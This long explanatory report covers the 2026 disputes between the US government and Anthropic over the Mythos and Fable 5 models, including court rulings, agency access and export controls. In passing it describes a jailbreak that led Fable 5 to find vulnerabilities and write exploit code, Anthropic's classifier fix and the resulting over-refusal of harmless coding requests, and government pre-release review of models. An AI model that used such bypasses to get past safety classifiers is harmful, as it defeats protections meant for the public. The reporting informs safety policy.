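This finding lends some support to the idea that NSA analysts got late notice in June because they had a copy of Mythos that Anthropic could not switch off remotely. But Lin was describing Claude on Pentagon systems in general, and the NSA's access through Glasswing may have worked differently.

Lin used the NSA's adoption of Mythos as evidence against the government, which had not explained why it would work on such sensitive projects with a company it believed might sabotage its systems. She also cited an email from March 4, a day after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

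The NSA's use of Mythos did contradict the blacklisting, but it is weak evidence about whether Hegseth believed his own warning, because Wiles, not Hegseth, made the exception. The uses also carried different risks. A model failure during a battle could kill people, while one during a red team's search for software flaws would waste the team's time. The embedded engineers are harder to explain, because an agency that seriously suspected a supplier of sabotage would be unlikely to let the supplier's staff help build tools for offensive operations. The email is even stronger evidence, since it came from the official who had written the case for the designation.

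The administration kept sending mixed messages after the ruling. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government and Anthropic were "in tune together", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The next day Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk. Lawyers thought he probably meant the designation under the 2018 Act, which Lin had no power to review. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, said the government's position was contradictory.

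### The appeals court ruling in September

On September 25, D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao had already doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called AI models a "fundamental black box".

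The majority relied on the Act's broad definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers the chance that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. They held that this person need not have bad motives, so Anthropic's restrictions could make it a risk even if it adopted them for good reasons. On the point about remote access, they said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

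Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". It appears in the Act beside words such as "sabotage", so she took it to mean deliberate and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News]' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being officially declared a security threat.

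She identifies the main difficulty with the majority's reading. Many software contracts limit what a customer may do, and every AI developer shapes its models through training. If a disagreement over those limits is enough to invoke the Act, a defence secretary could use it against almost any AI supplier that refuses a contract term. The majority's best reply is that military systems are a special case, in which even a well-meant refusal could be dangerous.

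The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny, because that law has a narrower definition. But the two courts disagree about the Constitution. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards.

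Evidence supports both accounts of Hegseth's motive. He tied his threat to the contract from the start, and he acted after the deadline for accepting his terms had passed. But the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and Michael complained repeatedly in his memo about the company's public statements. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all other business with Anthropic. The courts saw the motive differently partly because they were judging different actions. The California case included that wider ban, while the judges in Washington were reviewing Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

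### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

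While that request was pending, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling stopped it from enforcing Hegseth's wider ban. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had excluded Anthropic, so the agency still needed an exception to use Mythos.

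## What were other federal agencies asking the White House for?

Civilian agencies wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own networks, and they asked the White House whether they could have the model and how to use it. On June 10, two days before the export controls, many of their technology chiefs were still waiting for answers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, received Mythos Preview around then. CISA had Mythos Preview while Mythos 5 was off, but it had no clear instructions from the White House.

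### What did the technology chiefs complain about?

The main account of these requests is Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), a Nextgov/FCW story that relies on five unnamed people. Defense One ran the same story as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. The story is about chief information officers, who run their agencies' computer systems and have to defend them against hackers. They were angry mostly at the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Sean Cairncross heads.

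Some officers wanted to know how they should use Mythos to scan for flaws, while others wanted to know why they did not have it. One of the five people said that ONCD had largely stopped agencies' technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models, while putting much of its energy into talks with industry. This person described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. A second person said that nobody had briefed them on Mythos and that there had been "zero communication" from ONCD.

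Only the first person made the harshest claims, including the one about the prohibition. The third was passing on what at least three chief information officers had said. ONCD did not respond to the reporters, and Anthropic declined to comment.

It is not clear what the "general prohibition" was. President Trump told every agency in February to stop using Anthropic's products, but a judge blocked that instruction in March. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the government, then restored Anthropic's technology to its earlier status and said it would offer the company's models in its own chat tool. Civilian agencies could therefore use ordinary Claude models. The prohibition was probably an informal instruction about Mythos, or about new dealings with the company, rather than a ban on everything Anthropic made. Some officials may also have chosen not to approach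 a company the President had denounced, since the injunction did not require them to.

### ONCD's side

The fourth person was more sympathetic to ONCD and said it had lobbied for wider access to advanced models in some cases, though its approach "may not be uniform". This fits an April Axios report that named Cairncross among the officials negotiating access to Mythos for more civilian agencies. The office could have been arguing for access inside the White House without telling the agencies.

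ONCD was also short of people. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* put the office's staff at a few dozen and noted that the office had reportedly led much of the drafting of Trump's June executive order on AI security. In the weeks before the Nextgov/FCW story, several senior ONCD officials, including the head of policy, had made plans to leave. For part of the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more organisations, so ONCD was in a poor position to promise it to every department.

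None of this explains why ONCD could not have told the agencies it had no answer yet. Most of the complaints were about ONCD's silence, and a short message would have resolved some of them.

The fourth person also thought that agencies differed in how much they wanted Mythos, partly because some had better security programmes than others. An agency that scans its systems gets a list of possible flaws. Its staff then have to check which are real, decide which matter most, and fix them or limit the damage they could do. If a flaw is in a commercial product, the agency usually has to wait for the manufacturer's update. A department that already has a long queue of updates to install would gain little from finding more flaws.

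According to the third person, some chief information officers had similarly concluded that they could not wait for access and were working with industry to install updates faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more of the repairs. These steps would help against any attacker with a powerful model, even if the agency never got Mythos. But outside companies will not tell an agency about flaws in software it wrote itself, where a scan with Mythos would help most.

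### What had the Barbaccia memo promised?

The agencies had some reason to expect more. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, federal chief information officer Gregory Barbaccia emailed technology and security chiefs at the Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access." Barbaccia works at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets technology rules for civilian agencies. Bloomberg obtained the email and reported on it two days later in a story that the Miami Herald reprinted as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

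Barbaccia wrote that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told the recipients to expect more information in the coming weeks, but gave no date and did not promise them the model. Bloomberg did not report how the modified version would differ from the one Anthropic's partners were using. The recipients included officials at the Treasury, Justice, State and Homeland Security departments, and at the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

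On April 17, an OMB spokesperson played down the email, saying that there was no policy process on the issue and that OMB was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). The denial doesn't strictly contradict the email, since Barbaccia had written only of "potentially" releasing something. But a technology chief who read the email on Tuesday and the denial on Friday could reasonably have been unsure what OMB planned.

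Barbaccia himself was cautious about the model. In an April 28 interview, CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic's Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026), he said he had seen only evaluations and benchmark tests of Mythos, and that it was not yet clear how it would do against a network with human defenders and alarms. He thought its speed could help analysts work through the government's long catalogue of known software flaws. He also warned that some flaws hardly matter in practice, such as one that an attacker could use only for a few nanoseconds while a computer starts up.

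In the same interview, Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, although Axios had reported nine days earlier that the NSA was using it. He may have meant civilian agencies, which OMB's technology rules mainly cover. He also said that ONCD was coordinating the government's approach, which helps explain why the chief information officers later blamed that office rather than his.

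### The April draft guidance

On April 29, Axios reported that the White House was developing a more ambitious plan, guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation and adopt new Anthropic models, including Mythos. It had invited companies from several industries to meetings that week, including "table reads" of possible wording. One version of the guidance could have reversed an OMB directive against using Anthropic in the government. A source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House replied that any policy announcement would come from the President and that anything else was speculation.

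There is no public sign that the White House issued either the guidance Axios described or the follow-up Barbaccia had promised. In early July, the White House list of OMB memoranda included five issued after the launch of Mythos Preview, on adjusting penalties for inflation, commercial purchasing, the reopening of the Department of Homeland Security, network monitoring, and moving to new forms of encryption. OMB could have sent instructions privately, but the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW in June had evidently not seen any that answered their questions.

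Parts of the draft may have survived in other documents. Axios's sources expected the guidance to be part of an executive action on the government's use of AI, and Trump signed two such documents in early June. One was the executive order on AI security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the order as encouraging access to the most advanced models for federal agencies "where appropriate". That phrase didn't settle the chief information officers' question, and they were still complaining a week after Trump signed the order.

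### Who briefed the agencies instead?

Anthropic itself briefed federal chief information officers on May 7 and 8, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The sessions were mostly about how to defend systems against attackers who have models like Mythos. Anthropic could not tell agencies whether they were allowed to use the model, because that was the government's decision. Relying on the briefings also had a drawback, since Anthropic hoped to sell its products to the same officials.

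The company's staff also briefed Congress, demonstrating Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed session on May 13. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, an attendee said members asked whether the government was using the model, where CISA stood, and what effect the supply-chain-risk designation was having.

On the same day, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Cairncross, asking ONCD to set up a voluntary system through which AI companies would give trusted defenders early access to their models (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The system would cover who was eligible, what users could do with a model and how a company would withdraw access after misuse. It would also make sure that CISA and other relevant agencies got access. This was close to what the chief information officers wanted, though the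 members also had private companies and volunteer software developers in mind.

They were just as concerned about what happens after a model finds a flaw. They noted that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced Mythos Preview, so they asked ONCD for a plan to check, rank and pass on a flood of new reports. They also requested a staff briefing within 30 days. That deadline fell on June 12, the day Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic.

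### How did CISA get Mythos?

CISA had an unusually strong case for access to the model because its job includes protecting other agencies. Anthropic was briefing it on the risks and benefits of Mythos Preview when the model launched, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios reported that CISA did not have access, although the NSA did. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model, and the Treasury Department was negotiating for access.

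Nobody has explained the delay. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had played a part. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and that Trump's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. A source told Axios that Trump associated CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also went through a shutdown that spring, and OMB's memorandum on reopening it is dated April 30.

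By early June, officials were considering a much larger role for CISA, in which it would use Mythos to scan networks across the government for flaws reachable from the internet and other weaknesses. Three people described these discussions in Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). One of them, a White House official, said that CISA did not yet use the model but access was "imminent".

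A central service of this kind would have met some of the chief information officers' requests. Agencies with few security specialists would not have needed to learn to run Mythos, and the government would have had fewer users to vet. But CISA, with a third fewer people, would have had to handle the results for every agency, and each agency would still have had to make its own repairs. On June 10, Andersen cautioned reporters that nothing was "a magic wand" for fixing vulnerabilities and that using AI would involve a training curve.

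CISA got full access to Mythos Preview at about the same time. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, published on June 17, cited a US official who said the agency had received the model around a week earlier, and a second person who confirmed the access. "Full" suggests that CISA did not receive the modified version Barbaccia had mentioned in April, though neither source addressed this. The official also said ONCD had still not set clear parameters for CISA's use of the model.

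### Why could CISA have Preview while Mythos 5 was off?

Lutnick's letter did not name Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not need an export licence to let CISA use it, even if some of the agency's contractors were foreign. CISA may simply have been lucky with its timing, because it would have lost access within days if it had started with Mythos 5 instead.

Defense One wrote that Anthropic had provided both Mythos models only through Project Glasswing. If that is right, CISA's case shows that an American government agency could have Mythos Preview through Glasswing while the controls were in force. This supports the view that the order cut the NSA's red teams off only from Mythos 5. But CISA works mainly on civilian networks, and the red teams may have needed a copy on a classified one, so the comparison is limited.

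### The June 5 memorandum

While civilian agencies waited, Trump gave the military and intelligence agencies much clearer encouragement. On June 5 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agency heads had 120 days to review their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in new models from several companies. Officials had 90 days to plan for more computing power, including secure facilities for advanced AI. The director of the NSA, which was short of suitable chips, was among those who had to help with the plan.

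Parts of Trump's memorandum closely match the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic, though it does not name the company. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on a draft in April and also linked it to the Pentagon's complaints.

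Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year to the rule on ending contracts where national security requires it, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to the President's national security and science advisers within 30 days. Axios had described a similar way to keep Anthropic's models in April, without withdrawing the case against the company. Such an exception could have suited the NSA, but no report says it received one.

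A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, and parts of the NSA later lost access to it. Trump had wanted to stop a company or an enemy from taking away a tool the government relied on, but the memorandum does not address a company doing so because of the government's own order. Agencies had also had only that week to change their contracts, and a contract could not have excused Anthropic from complying with an export control.

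The memorandum did little to help the chief information officers. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role". That last phrase might include CISA, but it would be hard to apply to most of the government's everyday systems, which hold records that hackers also want, such as tax files and benefit claims. The civilian agencies had complained partly that the government treated their networks as less urgent, and the memorandum gave them no reason to think otherwise.

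### Civilian access since June

CISA was using Mythos by early July to look for bugs in government software. Three people told Reuters about the work on July 6, in a story Insurance Journal carried as *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). One said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across the government, was doing the scanning. Two said the team had already found many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not find out how much code the team had examined or how serious the bugs were, so this evidence is not enough to call the project a success. The story also does not specify which Mythos model the team was using.

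This job was somewhat different from the one officials had discussed in June, which was scanning agencies' networks. Such scans can reveal an exposed server or a program that needs an update. The Reuters sources described searching stored source code, where a model can find errors that nobody has noticed before. Government-owned code is a sensible place to start because an agency can correct it without waiting for a supplier.

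Most federal workers had access only to ordinary AI tools. FedScoop reported that by the summer, millions had been using ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude under government-wide deals that were about to expire. These deals show that civilian agencies had access to some Anthropic models, but a general-purpose Claude model is no substitute for Mythos in security work.

The public record does not show whether ONCD ever gave the chief information officers the instructions they had asked for. Starks (2026) reports in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that in late September, Cairncross was promoting using AI to defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and urging chief executives to monitor the AI agents working in it.

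## How were the limits lifted, and did the NSA get the model back?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the limits in two steps after more than two weeks of near-daily talks with Anthropic. On June 26 he let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Nobody has said publicly whether the NSA was among those organisations or whether it got Mythos 5 back.

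### Who took part in the talks?

Lutnick spent part of the weekend after the shutdown on calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Monday, June 15, technical staff from Anthropic met at the Commerce Department with researchers from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Anthropic group included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped write the company's account of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France.

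Sources disagree about whether Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part in the meeting. One told Reuters that he did, while another told WIRED that he did not. Axios reported that he spoke to Brown several times around then.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a story Dawn carried, that by June 16 the company's staff had met officials "virtually every day" since the government first contacted it. The White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also joined the technical discussions. Officials had planned a meeting with the CIA too, but it is unclear whether it took place.

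The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, and Anthropic wanted to put them back online. The Commerce Department was willing to let Fable 5 return, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak problem. But Anthropic did not believe any developer could stop every jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect resistance was impossible, Anthropic might only need to change its attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

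A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem and were only making small adjustments. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic had to do more. Agency heads then approved the work one by one.

The NSA was therefore helping to decide when the models could return while some of its staff were losing access to Mythos 5. Its reviewers presumably needed some access to Fable 5 to judge the new safeguards, which would be another reason only "parts" of the agency lost the technology. No report suggests that the reviewers asked for an exception for their red-team colleagues.

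Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials on June 12, and Brown became more prominent afterwards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction. One of Axios's sources denied that Brown had replaced Amodei and said Brown was useful because he could discuss the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Lutnick sent the June 12 order to Amodei but addressed his next two letters to Brown. By September, Lutnick was telling an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic," and saying that the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios's *Lutnick* (2026).

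### What did the letter of June 26 allow?

Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5. He listed them in an attachment, Annex A, which the government has not published. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the listed organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. It still needed one for foreign users at any other organisation. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

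The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign engineers work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. The more dangerous product came back first because Lutnick could control who got Mythos 5 with a list. Fable 5 is open to anyone who signs up, so officials had to be satisfied with its safeguards.

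The approved group consisted of more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor, which first reported the letter but did not name any of the agencies. A source told Reuters that many of the companies were in the Fortune 500 and that many belonged to Project Glasswing (carried by Hiru News as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*). Some later summaries describe the group too narrowly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions only American cybersecurity firms.

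The Commerce Department did not explain how it chose the partners, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026). John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, told Reuters, "No one knows how these companies are picked". Organisations left off the list had no published standard to meet. Although it had moved quickly, the department could have published its criteria and withheld the names, which might have told attackers who was using Mythos 5 to look for flaws.

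### The end of the controls

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 order in a letter to Brown on Tuesday, June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide either model to foreigners. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on Wednesday, July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that the controls lasted 18 days. Fable 5 had been offline for about 19 days. Some web pages wrongly date the restoration to June 18, perhaps through confusion with the 18-day figure. On June 18 the talks were still in their first week, and the NSA analysts had not yet heard that they would lose the model.

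Mythos 5 came back more gradually. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. So the end of the licence requirement did not by itself restore access for every former user. An update the next day said that access to both models "is now restored", but did not specify whether that included all of those partners.

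Lutnick's official reasons for lifting the controls were Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* noted that several outlets thought criticism from industry and fear of foreign competition had also contributed. Those pressures were real, but no official has confirmed that they changed the decision.

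The official explanation is incomplete because the June 12 order restricted foreigners, but none of the changes Anthropic announced involved checking users' nationality. Axios found it unclear how the company had addressed foreign access. A Russian or Chinese intelligence officer who could access Fable 5 before the order could presumably try the same route in July, although one way around the safeguards had been closed. This suggests that officials were more worried about what Fable 5 could be made to do than about who was using it.

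### What did Anthropic change?

The main change was a new classifier, trained to block the behaviour that Amazon's researchers had found. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic wrote that the classifier stopped this technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model might answer, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8.

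Anthropic still did not accept that the bypass had been dangerous. It had given the same task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic explained the bypass in terms of a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as well as clearly dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past them should reach only the harmless material. Asking a model to look for an ordinary bug might fall inside the margin, while asking it to chain several exploits would fall well beyond it. Anthropic thought Amazon's technique had reached only the margin. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the technique went further.

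The new classifier made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers looking for an ordinary mistake often ask the same questions as people looking for a security flaw, so a filter cannot always tell them apart. Anthropic said only that harmless requests would trigger the filter more often, although *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5 Fable 5* gave the impression that all routine coding would go to Opus 4.8.

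Users complained within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some found coding tasks more restricted and said the model would not answer basic biology questions. The new classifier is a likely cause of the coding problems but a less likely cause of the biology problems, because it dealt with cybersecurity and Fable 5 had launched with separate biology safeguards.

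Subscribers also complained about cost. Anthropic's paid plans let users spend only up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and the company planned to charge separately for the model after July 7. It later extended the included access to July 12. Nothing suggests that the government had asked for this limit.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the US official's statement to Axios that CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate. Both could be true if the researchers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted the one gap closed. If so, their opinion of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's view that taking the whole model offline was excessive. But the praise comes from Anthropic's summary, and the company had an interest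 in quoting it.

### What did Anthropic promise the government?

Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in his June 30 letter, which Reuters saw. The company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, Sobhan wrote.

Anthropic gave more detail in its own post:

- **Early access:** Before it releases a model that is a major advance in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will let "designated government partners" test the model and its safeguards. Its own technical staff will work alongside the testers.
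- **Information about misuse:** The company will investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
- **Joint research:** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power.
- **Common standards:** It will help the government and other developers to agree on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

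Some of what Anthropic promised was not new, since it had been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. Anthropic did not specify how early it would give the government a model or how much computing power it would provide. Lutnick could still press the company to keep its promises, because he had kept the option of restoring the licence requirement.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four scores, which measure how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first score reflects the argument Anthropic had made to officials on June 12. By the company's account, Amazon's technique would score low on it because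 weaker models could find the same flaws.

A shared scale might have helped in June, when Amodei and the officials had no agreed way to judge the problem. It would not have settled the dispute by itself, because they also disagreed about what else the technique could unlock.

### Was the NSA in Annex A?

Nobody has published the list or named the NSA as being on it. The best reason to think the NSA was on it is that the list included government agencies and many Glasswing members, and the NSA was both. The agency also took part in the talks, so officials are unlikely to have overlooked it.

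There are also reasons to doubt that the NSA was among the approved organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic described the group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". That phrase usually refers to power grids, banks and the like, not a spy agency's internal networks. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was also still trying to get rid of Anthropic's products. On balance the NSA was probably approved, but this is a guess based on the kinds of organisation that were.

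The NSA did not strictly need to be on the list, since the June 12 order had never covered its American staff. But Anthropic used the list to decide whose access to restore first.

### Did its red teams resume?

No news report, official statement or court record made public since July shows whether the red teams or the analysts got Mythos 5 back. Kelley and DiMolfetta, whose outlet had reported the loss in June, wrote on July 1 that the NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos and was "among those affected" by the order, but they did not report that the agency had regained access. GovCon Wire had also mentioned the loss on June 29 without saying that access had been restored.

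Chatham House wrote on July 2 that Anthropic engineers "reportedly help" the NSA to use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Chatham House was probably summarizing reports from early June, so the present tense does not show that the work was continuing. It also did not specify the version of Mythos, and the order never covered the older Mythos Preview.

Ending the controls could have been enough to restore the red teams' access without a contract. A US official had said their authority came through Project Glasswing, which the NSA had joined before its classified contract was finished. If Anthropic treated the agency like its other American partners, the red teams could have returned to that arrangement. No one has reported that the contract was a condition for getting Mythos 5 back.

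Several things could still have delayed the NSA's testers. Anthropic was restoring its partners' access in stages. If the NSA had run Mythos 5 on a classified network and then removed it, someone would have had to reinstall it. The agency's managers might also have wanted new approval before letting testers use the model on sensitive systems. Lutnick's letters did not lift the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products, so the NSA still needed its exception from the White House.

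Anthropic's promise of early access may have given the NSA another way to get future models. Anthropic did not name its "designated government partners", but the NSA would be an obvious choice after it helped judge the safeguards for Fable 5. That access is for testing a model before its release, but a red team needs a model it can keep using on its own networks afterwards.

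## What governs such limits now, and could an agency be cut off again?

An agency could lose a model the same way again. President Trump has signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, and six companies have signed a voluntary safety accord. But nothing the government has published stops the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one of June 12, requires it to give notice first, or exempts government users. An agency's best protection is to have its own copy of the model or a separate service that only cleared Americans can reach.

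### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order lets AI developers show the government a powerful model before they release it. It also directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and others.

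A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If the model would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. Earlier drafts of the executive order set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

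All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the review process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The White House had until August 1 to work out the details. It said it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. On August 4, officials reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

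*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a version close to the one they plan to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. Models under review stay in high-security environments that log who uses them. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

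The NSA may have more influence than the published order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It did not name the models or explain how officials stopped them. Such rejections are hard to reconcile with a voluntary process, unless companies treat the government's requests as instructions because they know what happened to Anthropic in June.

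### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government had made a request of this kind before the framework existed. On June 26, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes a launch statement from that day without naming the developer, but the details match OpenAI's. The company wrote that it had "shared with the government" who the partners were, but this doesn't make clear whether officials approved each one or only received the list. It called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

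OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on July 9, after about two weeks. An agency that wanted the model might have had to wait, but it would not have lost a tool its staff were already using.

Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reported. By August, three of the leading developers had worked with officials on new models, and only Anthropic had received an export-control order.

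### The senators' letter

Five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and four other officials on August 3 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that companies and their customers could not predict. They warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice would avoid building it into important work, and might choose a Chinese one instead.

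They asked nine questions, including which legal powers the administration planned to use, whether it would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States, and how this fitted with a voluntary executive order. They also asked what notice a company would receive, whether it could respond with technical evidence, and how it could appeal. Another question was about officials asking a company to change a model while raising the prospect of export controls. If VandeHei is right that officials have pulled back several models, that question has become more important since August.

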